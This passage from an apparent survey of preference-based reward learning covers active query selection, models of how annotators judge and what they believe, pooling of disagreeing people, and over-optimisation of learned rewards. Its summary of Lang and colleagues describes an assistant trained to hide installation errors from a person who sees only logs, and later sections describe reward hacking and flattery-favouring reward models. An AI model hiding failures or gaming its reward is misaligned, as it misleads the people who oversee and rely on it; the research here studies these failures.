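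Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite. They want a reward model that picks the preferred answer in every pair. For that purpose, a pair whose estimated difference in reward is 3, give or take 2, needs no more questions, because the difference is positive anywhere in that range. A pair estimated at 0.2, give or take 0.5, is still undecided. Earlier methods would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

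remaining uncertainty = half-width of the range − size of the estimated difference

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They proved that the saving can be large. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the difference is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small ε. A standard rule based on width alone needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also have a second, more elaborate algorithm. If no preference is too strong, the main term in its number of questions is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. It has to ask all its questions again at the end, because the statistical bound doesn't cover answers to questions that depended on earlier answers.

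In the 200-answer example, about half the answers go to the one nearly tied pair. With β = 1, a person orders that pair correctly only 52.5% of the time, and a robot that chose the wrong option would lose 0.1 in reward. The rule suits someone who needs every pair in the right order, but someone who only cares about the final behaviour could skip that pair.

Zhao and Jun ran their main test on human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, which makes the uncertainty much easier to estimate. Over 50 runs, with 50 questions per batch, their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. One standard rule did well early and then stalled, while another, which always selects the closest pair, started slowly and nearly caught up. The resulting reward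 models were also better at picking the best of eight answers to a prompt, according to two other reward models. Zhao and Jun leave open how much this would improve a language model trained on the rewards.

### The same questions with different estimates of uncertainty

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared questions chosen by approximate information gain with random ones, for all five approximations, on 12 robotics and maze tasks. They measured how quickly the learner's predictions of other answers improved. Each learner started with 8 answers, then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. Simulated people gave noisily rational answers, 5% to 15% of which were mistakes.

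| Approximation | Average improvement from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its questions, but the subspace method was better overall. With chosen questions, the subspace method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Choosing added only 0.01 to its score, so with random questions it would still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. Improving the learner therefore helped more than improving the ensemble's questions. The subspace method had less room to gain from good questions because it learned so much from random ones.

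When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer, instead of by information gain, the two best methods no longer did better than with random questions. Entropy is only the first term of the information-gain formula, so it doesn't penalize questions the person would find hard.

These results concern the reward, but Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards learned from chosen questions. All five approximations led to similar behaviour, which was equal to or slightly worse than behaviour trained on the true rewards. This is only weak evidence that the differences in reward don't matter, because the tasks came from the same benchmark collection in which Shin and colleagues found that training on zero rewards often works. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the answers came from real online workers, who disagreed with one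 another.

### Noise and the flexibility of the reward model

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people using assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The learner has to find out both what each control setting does to a person's body and how much the person values the results. For each question, the person tries a new setting and compares it with the last one.

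One study compared choosing settings at random, by information gain and by a *lookahead* rule. The lookahead rule simulates the possible results of trying a setting, updates both models for each result, and calculates how much this would reduce uncertainty about a set of other undecided comparisons. With 30 simulated people and eight measured outcomes, the learner needed 958 questions to bring its prediction errors down to 10% when they were chosen at random, 563 with information gain and 413 with lookahead.

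The size of the advantage depended on the test:

- When one option was clearly better, information gain did worse than random questions. Lookahead kept its advantage, which was largest when the options were close in value.
- With the largest number of outcomes, information gain also needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it was drawn to regions with little data, where the sampled reward functions disagree only because each extrapolates differently.
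- Noise increased the number of questions for every method, but it also increased the percentage saved by choosing. Park and Collins attribute this to information gain's allowance for the person's own inconsistency.

The reward model also had to be flexible enough. With a linear reward function, errors levelled off above 10% even with lookahead, while a flexible one kept improving. A linear function can only rise or fall as assistance increases, so it can't represent a person who is most comfortable with a moderate amount, and better questions don't fix this. Leaving out an outcome the person cared about did more damage than including irrelevant ones.

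### Fewer questions and less effort

At two minutes per question, the 545 questions that lookahead eliminates would take a person about 18 hours. The remaining 413 would still take almost 14 hours, and Park and Collins haven't yet tried the method on real users. About 50 questions, or 100 minutes, are enough if the method only has to distinguish options that differ moderately in value.

Choosing questions saves much less time when each one is quick to answer. Christiano and colleagues asked people 700 questions for each simulated robot, which takes 47 minutes at 4 seconds each. Halving the number would save 23 minutes. But if the person had to wait 45 seconds for the program to choose each of the remaining 350, as users of DemPref did, the waiting would add more than four hours.

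The computing time needed to choose questions can also cancel the benefit. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with chosen pairs and 9 with random ones. The extra time is hard to justify when a program supplies the labels, but it might be worthwhile if a doctor had to read two long medical answers for each label.

Choosing questions may not save people any work if the program chooses from questions they have already answered. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people taught a simulated robot to reach a goal in a maze. Each person first answered 100 random questions, and the program then chose among those. Choosing by ensemble disagreement gave the best result, with a score of 123 compared with 135 for the true rewards.

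## What a person's answers reveal besides preference

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that a person adds up the rewards in each of two clips and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total. A clip's total is its *partial return*, and the Bradley–Terry rule turns the difference between two partial returns into the probability that the person prefers one clip to the other. But people may judge something other than the rewards in the clip, and their answers also depend on what they believe and what they can see. When a dataset pools many people's answers, the result also depends on who answered.

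### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping an almost certain crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so partial return favours the first. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect that most people would prefer the second.

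They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its decisions lowered the return that was available at the start. If moves have certain results and there is no discounting,

regret of a clip = value of its first state − (rewards in the clip + value of its last state)

where the value of a state is the best return available from there. The choice rule is still Bradley–Terry, with minus the regret in place of the reward.

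When actions have random results, the formula uses the average result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The two models give different results in the earlier task with a gate, a bench and a door. With γ = 0.9, the gate has a value of 4.5 and the bench 5. Each clip in this table is a single move.

| Move | Reward | Reward + discounted value of next state | Regret |
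|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to door | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Gate to bench | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Bench to door | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Staying at the gate | 0 | 4.05 | 0.45 |

With β = 1, someone who judges by partial return prefers "gate to door" to "gate to bench" 98% of the time, while someone who judges by regret prefers "gate to bench" 62% of the time.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. In this task, the learner would mistake the negated regrets (−0.5, 0, 0 and −0.45) for the rewards. These are the original rewards after potential-based shaping, with each state's value as its potential. They therefore rank all policies correctly here, but may not if the environment changes.

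Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether the learner's reward estimates are all too high by the same amount. If they are all 1 too high, going by way of the bench earns 1.9 and staying at the gate forever earns 5.5, so the robot never leaves. Knox and colleagues report that this ambiguity dramatically affected their experiments. They proved that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas answers based on partial return may not.

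Error-free answers based on partial return only rank outcomes, so they can't show whether a gamble is worth taking, but answers based on regret can. Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble, even in a clip where it loses, though people who have just watched the loss may not judge this way.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people by teaching online workers a delivery game in which players earned or lost imaginary money on a grid of roads. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model therefore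 fitted better but left most of the variation unexplained.

The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model when the learner had between 18 and 91 comparisons, and both models always did with 181 or more. The experimenters had chosen some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question could influence which they judge. If so, a researcher could choose a model of how people answer and then teach people to answer that way. Later experiments have shown that instructions and examples can change people's answers, but they changed what people believed rather than teaching them a rule for answering.

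### Beliefs about the machine and the world

The regret model assumes that people judge a decision as if the machine will act perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect behaviour in the formula with the behaviour the person expects from the machine after training.

Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. For illustration, suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 8, and going over the edge is worth −100. Someone who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. Someone who expects the car to go over the edge on 5% of trips values the cliff road at only 4.5, so they prefer the inland road. A learner that assumes this person expects perfect driving may infer that they dislike cliffs or don't mind a slow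 journey.

A person who overestimates the car can do more damage, because the car may learn to take a road it can't drive safely. Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that annotators should base their answers on the best policy that training can produce. They prove that misjudging the value of one move by δ lowers the trained policy's return by at most δ ÷ (1 − γ), if the clips are single moves, the answers contain no random errors, and the policy matches every answer.

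They extend this bound to several misjudged moves by using the largest δ, but this fails if a person misjudges two moves in the same state in opposite directions. Someone who underrates the best move by 0.6 and overrates another by 0.6 can prefer the second move even when it is 1 worse, so the bound would have to be up to twice as large.

In a simulation, annotators' accurate beliefs about an agent's control improved results in some cases but not others. The agent crossed a grid with two cliff squares and sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, feedback from simulated annotators who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for annotators who expected perfect control. When only a tenth were random, annotators who expected perfect control did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5 for those who knew about the random moves.

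Dandekar and colleagues then asked people to compare clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident in. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, a small effect). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The study therefore shows that a video can influence answers, but gives little indication of how much annotators' ordinary beliefs distort them.

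People can also be wrong about the environment. Reddy and colleagues found signs of this in how people control a spacecraft, and Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such mistakes also affect feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan an elf's route to a cookie across a map full of holes. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

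Participants compared routes, dragged a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that forced Elfie to stop and replan. The warning about slippery ground shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation in total towards routes that kept away from the holes. The shift appeared in all three kinds of feedback, with no significant difference between them. A learner that knew the ground was stable could therefore wrongly conclude that people prefer longer routes, and switching from comparisons to corrections wouldn't prevent this mistake.

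Before giving feedback, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip near a hole. Changes in this rating accounted for about 55% of the effect among people who saw a grassy map and 33% among those who saw an icy one. The rest had other causes. Some participants may have given the feedback they thought was expected, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a path. The instructions were also much blunter than most everyday misconceptions.

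### Answers based on a partial view

Even a person with accurate general beliefs may have to guess what happened in a particular case. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who sees only part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the returns they expect under that belief. Standard RLHF treats those answers as if the person had seen everything. With unlimited data, it trains a policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the person.

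In one example, an assistant can install software, and the person sees only a log. Installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −5, a failure whose error message the assistant has hidden −6, and not trying 0. The log is silent both when the assistant hides a failure and when it doesn't try, and the person thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| Assistant's policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the person |
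|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Standard RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors unless the person is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the trained policy looks better than the truly best policy and that the person overestimates its return by more on average. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

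The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which a policy sacrifices real return to stop the person from underestimating it. Suppose another installation always succeeds but normally leaves a silent log. A silent success is worth 6, a success with a long and annoying log is worth 4, and skipping the installation is worth 0. If the person thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, they value it at 3, so RLHF favours the long log. More trust doesn't solve this, because once the person is more than two-thirds confident that silence means success, they rate the silent log above the long one, and the assistant can get that higher rating without installing anything.

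Lang and colleagues proved that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best. How good a policy looks minus how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse must have a larger difference, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation.

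A learner that knows what the person believes can correct for some of this. It looks for returns that would produce the person's answers under those beliefs, but more than one set may fit. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the person thinks both cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only their average value from the answers. Values of 6 and 6 fit as well as 106 and −94, and an assistant that learned the second pair might always switch off the messages. In four small simulations, the standard method always chose the wrong policy, while a learner that modelled the person's beliefs chose the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the answers hadn't removed the ambiguity.

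Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs as a list of features that the person thinks are present. In this theory, the person scores each example by adding up the values of those features.

Suppose a programmer scores blocks of code, and one valid block contains a security flaw that they don't notice. They give it 2, the value they place on valid code. If they never notice flaws, their scores don't show how bad flaws are, and a learned reward function that favours flaws fits the scores perfectly. Suppose the learner then adds a valid block with an obvious flaw, and the programmer gives it −8. Since valid code is worth 2, a flaw must be worth −10. If the learner's model of the programmer includes the fact that they missed the flaw in the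 earlier block, it can calculate that the earlier block should also have scored −8.

Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if every possible trajectory's true feature list is a weighted sum of the feature lists the person perceived. So the person can misread some examples, as long as they notice each important feature often enough and the learner knows what they noticed. Prior knowledge of the rewards can sometimes replace a missing example.

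The learner can use a broader model of the person's beliefs instead of an exact one, if the broader model can represent every combination of true returns and scores that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained network, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

### Pooling people who disagree

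All of this concerns one person at a time, but training data usually come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, mood and instructions.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time, but a few don't get information they badly need.

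Standard training ranks answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this also holds with hidden context, if the data include every pair equally often. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average value in every pair.

Suppose five students compare three answers. Three of them need financial aid and two don't.

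| Answer | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Essay advice | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Campus tours | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Three of the five students prefer grants to each alternative, and grants have by far the highest average value. But essay advice wins the Borda count because all five students prefer it to campus tours. If campus tours had not been an option, grants would have won.

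The three students could also get the result they want by lying. If they claimed to prefer campus tours to essay advice, the win rate of essay advice would fall to 40% and that of tours would rise to only 50%, so grants would come first. The Borda count therefore gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. This condition is plausible for one person's random lapses, but not for a grant that matters a lot to some people and very little to others.

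They also studied a public dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

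Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. The range should be wide when people, or sets of instructions, disagree. Scoring each answer by the value near the bottom of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13% in one version and from 30% to 20% in another, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This handles disagreement cautiously, but it doesn't recover the average values.

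### Whether better questions can help

Asking people to compare only complete trips from the same starting point avoids some of these problems. Knox and colleagues point out that partial return and regret give the same predictions for such trips if each move has only one possible result. It then doesn't matter which measure people use. But complete trips reveal less about the individual rewards than short clips do.

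A learner can also ask people for more than a choice. It could ask how slippery they think the ground is, as Shaheen and colleagues did, and use that to interpret their other answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses people's stated reasons for their preferences, which can help the learner distinguish what a person cares about from what happened to accompany it. When conditions differed from those in training, the paper's reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives tested.

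Choosing comparisons more carefully can't solve the pooling problem in general. Procaccia and colleagues' impossibility result holds even with unlimited data, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result that holds even when every pair is compared. Numerical ratings could recover the average values, because a least-squares fit gives the average. But the ratings would have to be comparable between people, so that one person's 10 meant as much as another's.

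Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, presents a limit on learning from biased answers even when the learner can adapt its questions. It supposes that answers are biased on a share α of cases, and considers two possible worlds in which opposite options are better in those cases. The person names the better option with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. After n questions, the paper concludes, the learner's expected loss in at least one world must be at least

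(D ÷ 4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

where D is the loss from choosing the best policy for the wrong world, and κ measures how much the answers differ between the worlds. The paper adds that a learner which knows where the bias occurs can overcome it by taking a majority vote in those cases.

The proof doesn't work for the case it describes. Suppose the fast route is better in world 1, the scenic route is better in world 2, and ε is 0.1. The person names the better route 60% of the time in world 1 but only 40% of the time in world 2, so they say "fast" 60% of the time in both. κ should therefore be 0, but the paper's formula gives 0.081. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart however many questions it asks, and its expected loss is at least D ÷ 2 in one of them. A majority vote also fails, because it favours "fast" in both worlds.

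The formula for κ would be right if the person said "fast" 60% of the time in world 1 and 40% in world 2. But then they would name the better route 60% of the time in both worlds, which is ordinary noise, not systematic bias. More questions would solve the problem, as the formula implies. With α = 0.1, the lower bound after 1,000 questions is less than a ten-thousandth of D.

The paper's bound is therefore not useful for biased answers, but its example illustrates the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The learner needs a question that the person would answer differently in the two worlds. One option is a question whose correct answer the experimenter already knows. The person's response can reveal the direction of the bias if the same bias affects their other answers.

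## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

A learned reward function can fail even when every answer is correct, the human model is exactly right and the function predicts new answers very well. This problem is therefore separate from misspecification. It arises when a robot maximises the function, because doing so takes the robot to states that were rare or absent in the data.

### A rare route with a high score

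Suppose the courtyard has a third route to the door, down a flight of steps that would wreck the robot. The recorded trips rarely include this route, so the learner has little data on its value and estimates it much too high.

| Route | Share of recorded trips | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round by the paving | 60% | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Through the flower bed | 39.9% | 5.40 | 5.40 |
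| Down the steps | 0.1% | −10 | 8 |

On the recorded trips, the learned returns are wrong by only 0.018 on average. If a person who never makes mistakes compares random trips by different routes, the learner predicts 99.6% of the answers. But a robot that maximises the learned return takes the steps every time and loses 16.56 on each trip.

Maximising a learned reward favours options whose reward has been overestimated. If the learner had estimated −28 for the steps instead, it would have been just as wrong, but the robot would have stayed on the paving.

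A few comparisons involving the steps would correct this mistake. But no feedback from the courtyard with a lamp in every flower bed could distinguish a preference for flowers from a preference for lamps.

### When low error guarantees low regret

In a summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask which training data rule this out. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward function that fits it with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure ε as a fraction of the range of rewards and L as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

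Their first theorem is positive. If the data include every action in every state with some probability, they are safe for a small enough ε. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ) ÷ √2 × (range of returns ÷ range of rewards) × share of the rarest state-action pair × L

This bound is tight up to a factor of √2, and it requires the learned reward to be very accurate. The range of returns is at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. So if the rarest action makes up a millionth of the data and regret must stay below 10%, the average error can be at most about 7 parts in 100 million.

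In practice, ε depends on the amount of data and training. For a fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data, as in the steps example. Changing the data may not help. If 200 policies with regret of at least L have no state-action pairs in common, the pairs visited by at least one of them make up no more than 0.5% of any dataset, so no dataset is safe for an ε of 1%. Fluri and colleagues think this applies to chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in a huge number of languages and styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji.

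They also found an exact test for safety, which is whether the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. But computing the list requires the true reward function.

RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model after imitation. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as a way to stop the policy from drifting towards weaknesses in the reward model. If the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by the exponential of its learned reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A courtyard robot with the recorded mixture of routes as its reference policy would take the steps on 0.6% of trips. If the learned return for the steps were 20 instead of 8, it would take them on 99.9% of trips, although the average error on the data would rise only from 0.018 to 0.030.

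Making the steps rarer doesn't help. If they were ten times as rare, the learned return would need to be only 2.3 higher to overcome the penalty, but the overestimate could be ten times as large with the same average error.

The theorems on regularisation show that training with a penalty improves on the reference policy when ε is small enough, unless that policy is already the best one once the penalty is included. But for a fixed ε and penalty, the data can still be unsafe. In RLHF this happens if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition.

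In this worst-case analysis, data is unsafe if even one bad reward function fits it, even if no training program would find that function. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Experiments are needed to show which reward functions training actually finds.

### Rewards based on the wrong features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found bad learned rewards in three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced 324 trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert's actions with random ones, then used the true reward to compare all 52,326 possible pairs without error. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and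 an RL algorithm trained on that reward function for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the good one (277 against 124 for feeding), so the RL algorithm did not cause the failure.

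In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the network had put a small positive weight on speed. This had little effect at ordinary speeds, but when the arm spun fast enough, the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward. In the feeding task, almost every recorded spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward moving the spoon backwards rather than being close to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. T-REX made a similar mistake when it learned to reward long games of Pong.

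Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up:

- Removing features that had no effect on the true reward helped a great deal in Reacher. It didn't solve the feeding problem, because the spoon's position does matter and the network had only misread how.
- Adding a few mistakes to the answers (about 3% of them) made the policies much worse but left test accuracy as high as before. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.
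- When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success in that comparison fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

They also used EPIC to measure the learned rewards' distance from the true reward. In the feeding task, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the trained robots visited (0.164 against 0.130). So even a direct comparison with the true reward can be misleading if it uses only the training data.

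The failure doesn't always occur. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets scored the good policy about as high as the learned policy, or higher.

Language-model rewards pick up similar correlates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to any answer containing an apology. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make rewards less sensitive to length and flattery. They split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and compute the reward from only the first. They train the representation so that a second predictor can't predict people's preferences from the other part. They report more accurate rewards and less sensitivity to length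 and flattery in both mathematics and dialogue.

It isn't obvious why this should work in general. Any feature that correlates with people's choices in the data helps to predict them, even if it isn't the reason for them, so nothing in the training objective directly keeps a reliable correlate out of the first part.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

When the reward and the policy learn together, good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. For the HalfCheetah task, simulated people answered 2,000 comparisons following the Bradley–Terry rule, so the human model was exactly right. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between batches of questions, ran the reward learning ten times for each setting,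 and trained five new agents on each learned reward.

More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With eight million training steps, nearly all the comparisons concerned good running, whereas with one million they ranged from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that comparisons of mostly good running give little guidance to an agent that starts out moving at random. They argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has learned a policy rather than a reward. This matters most to someone who wants to reuse the reward, and reuse was the main argument for learning one.

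The same thing didn't happen in a small grid world, and the researchers warn that their tasks were simple.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Even with one fixed reward model, the amount of optimisation matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. Smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

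They used RL and also *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

RL: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is not the rationality parameter. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It then falls, and by d = 5 the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

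Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would still come with half a point more true reward on average. A decline requires another kind of error, such as overestimates of unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, although this result may depend on the training settings.

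Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

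Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The first term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give the learner no information about any others. If the answers' true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is expected to beat the average by only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, and this limit holds however the reward model is fitted.

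To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak for that proxy and stronger for the larger ones. The trend held when a third of the labels were wrong.

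If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only a quarter. The rule also suggests letting the budget K grow with log M, since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. But the theory explains only why improvement stops, because its proof uses an ideal proxy that rates every unseen answer as average. Extra optimisation never hurts with such a proxy, but neural networks rate unseen answers more erratically.

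### Asking again during training

If the robot starts taking the steps, a person who compares one of those trips with one on the paved route will quickly correct the learner. This is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment, in which asking every question at the start worked badly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with a small language model and a gold model as the annotator. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy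 from the original model each round was also safer, because a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Pooling old and new comparisons makes sense given McKinney and colleagues' result, since the old ones keep examples of bad behaviour in the data. But it isn't always enough. Tien and colleagues added ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds and compared them with one another and with all the old ones. The learned reward had high test accuracy, but the policy trained on it still behaved poorly.

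*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead updates the reward model using the policy's internal states, which looked clearly different when the policy was over-optimising.

### Caution where the reward is uncertain

A learner can also assign a lower reward to anything it has little information about. Suppose five networks value the steps at 8, 5, 3, −2 and −6 and agree on the other routes. Their average is 1.6 and their minimum is −6, and the robot stays on the paving if it uses either value.

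McKinney and colleagues saw this effect in a grid with two rooms, where the agent was rewarded for staying in one of them. The original agent rarely visited the other room, and single networks sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents did substantially better than the original, but almost as many did substantially worse and received almost no reward. When the predictions of five networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

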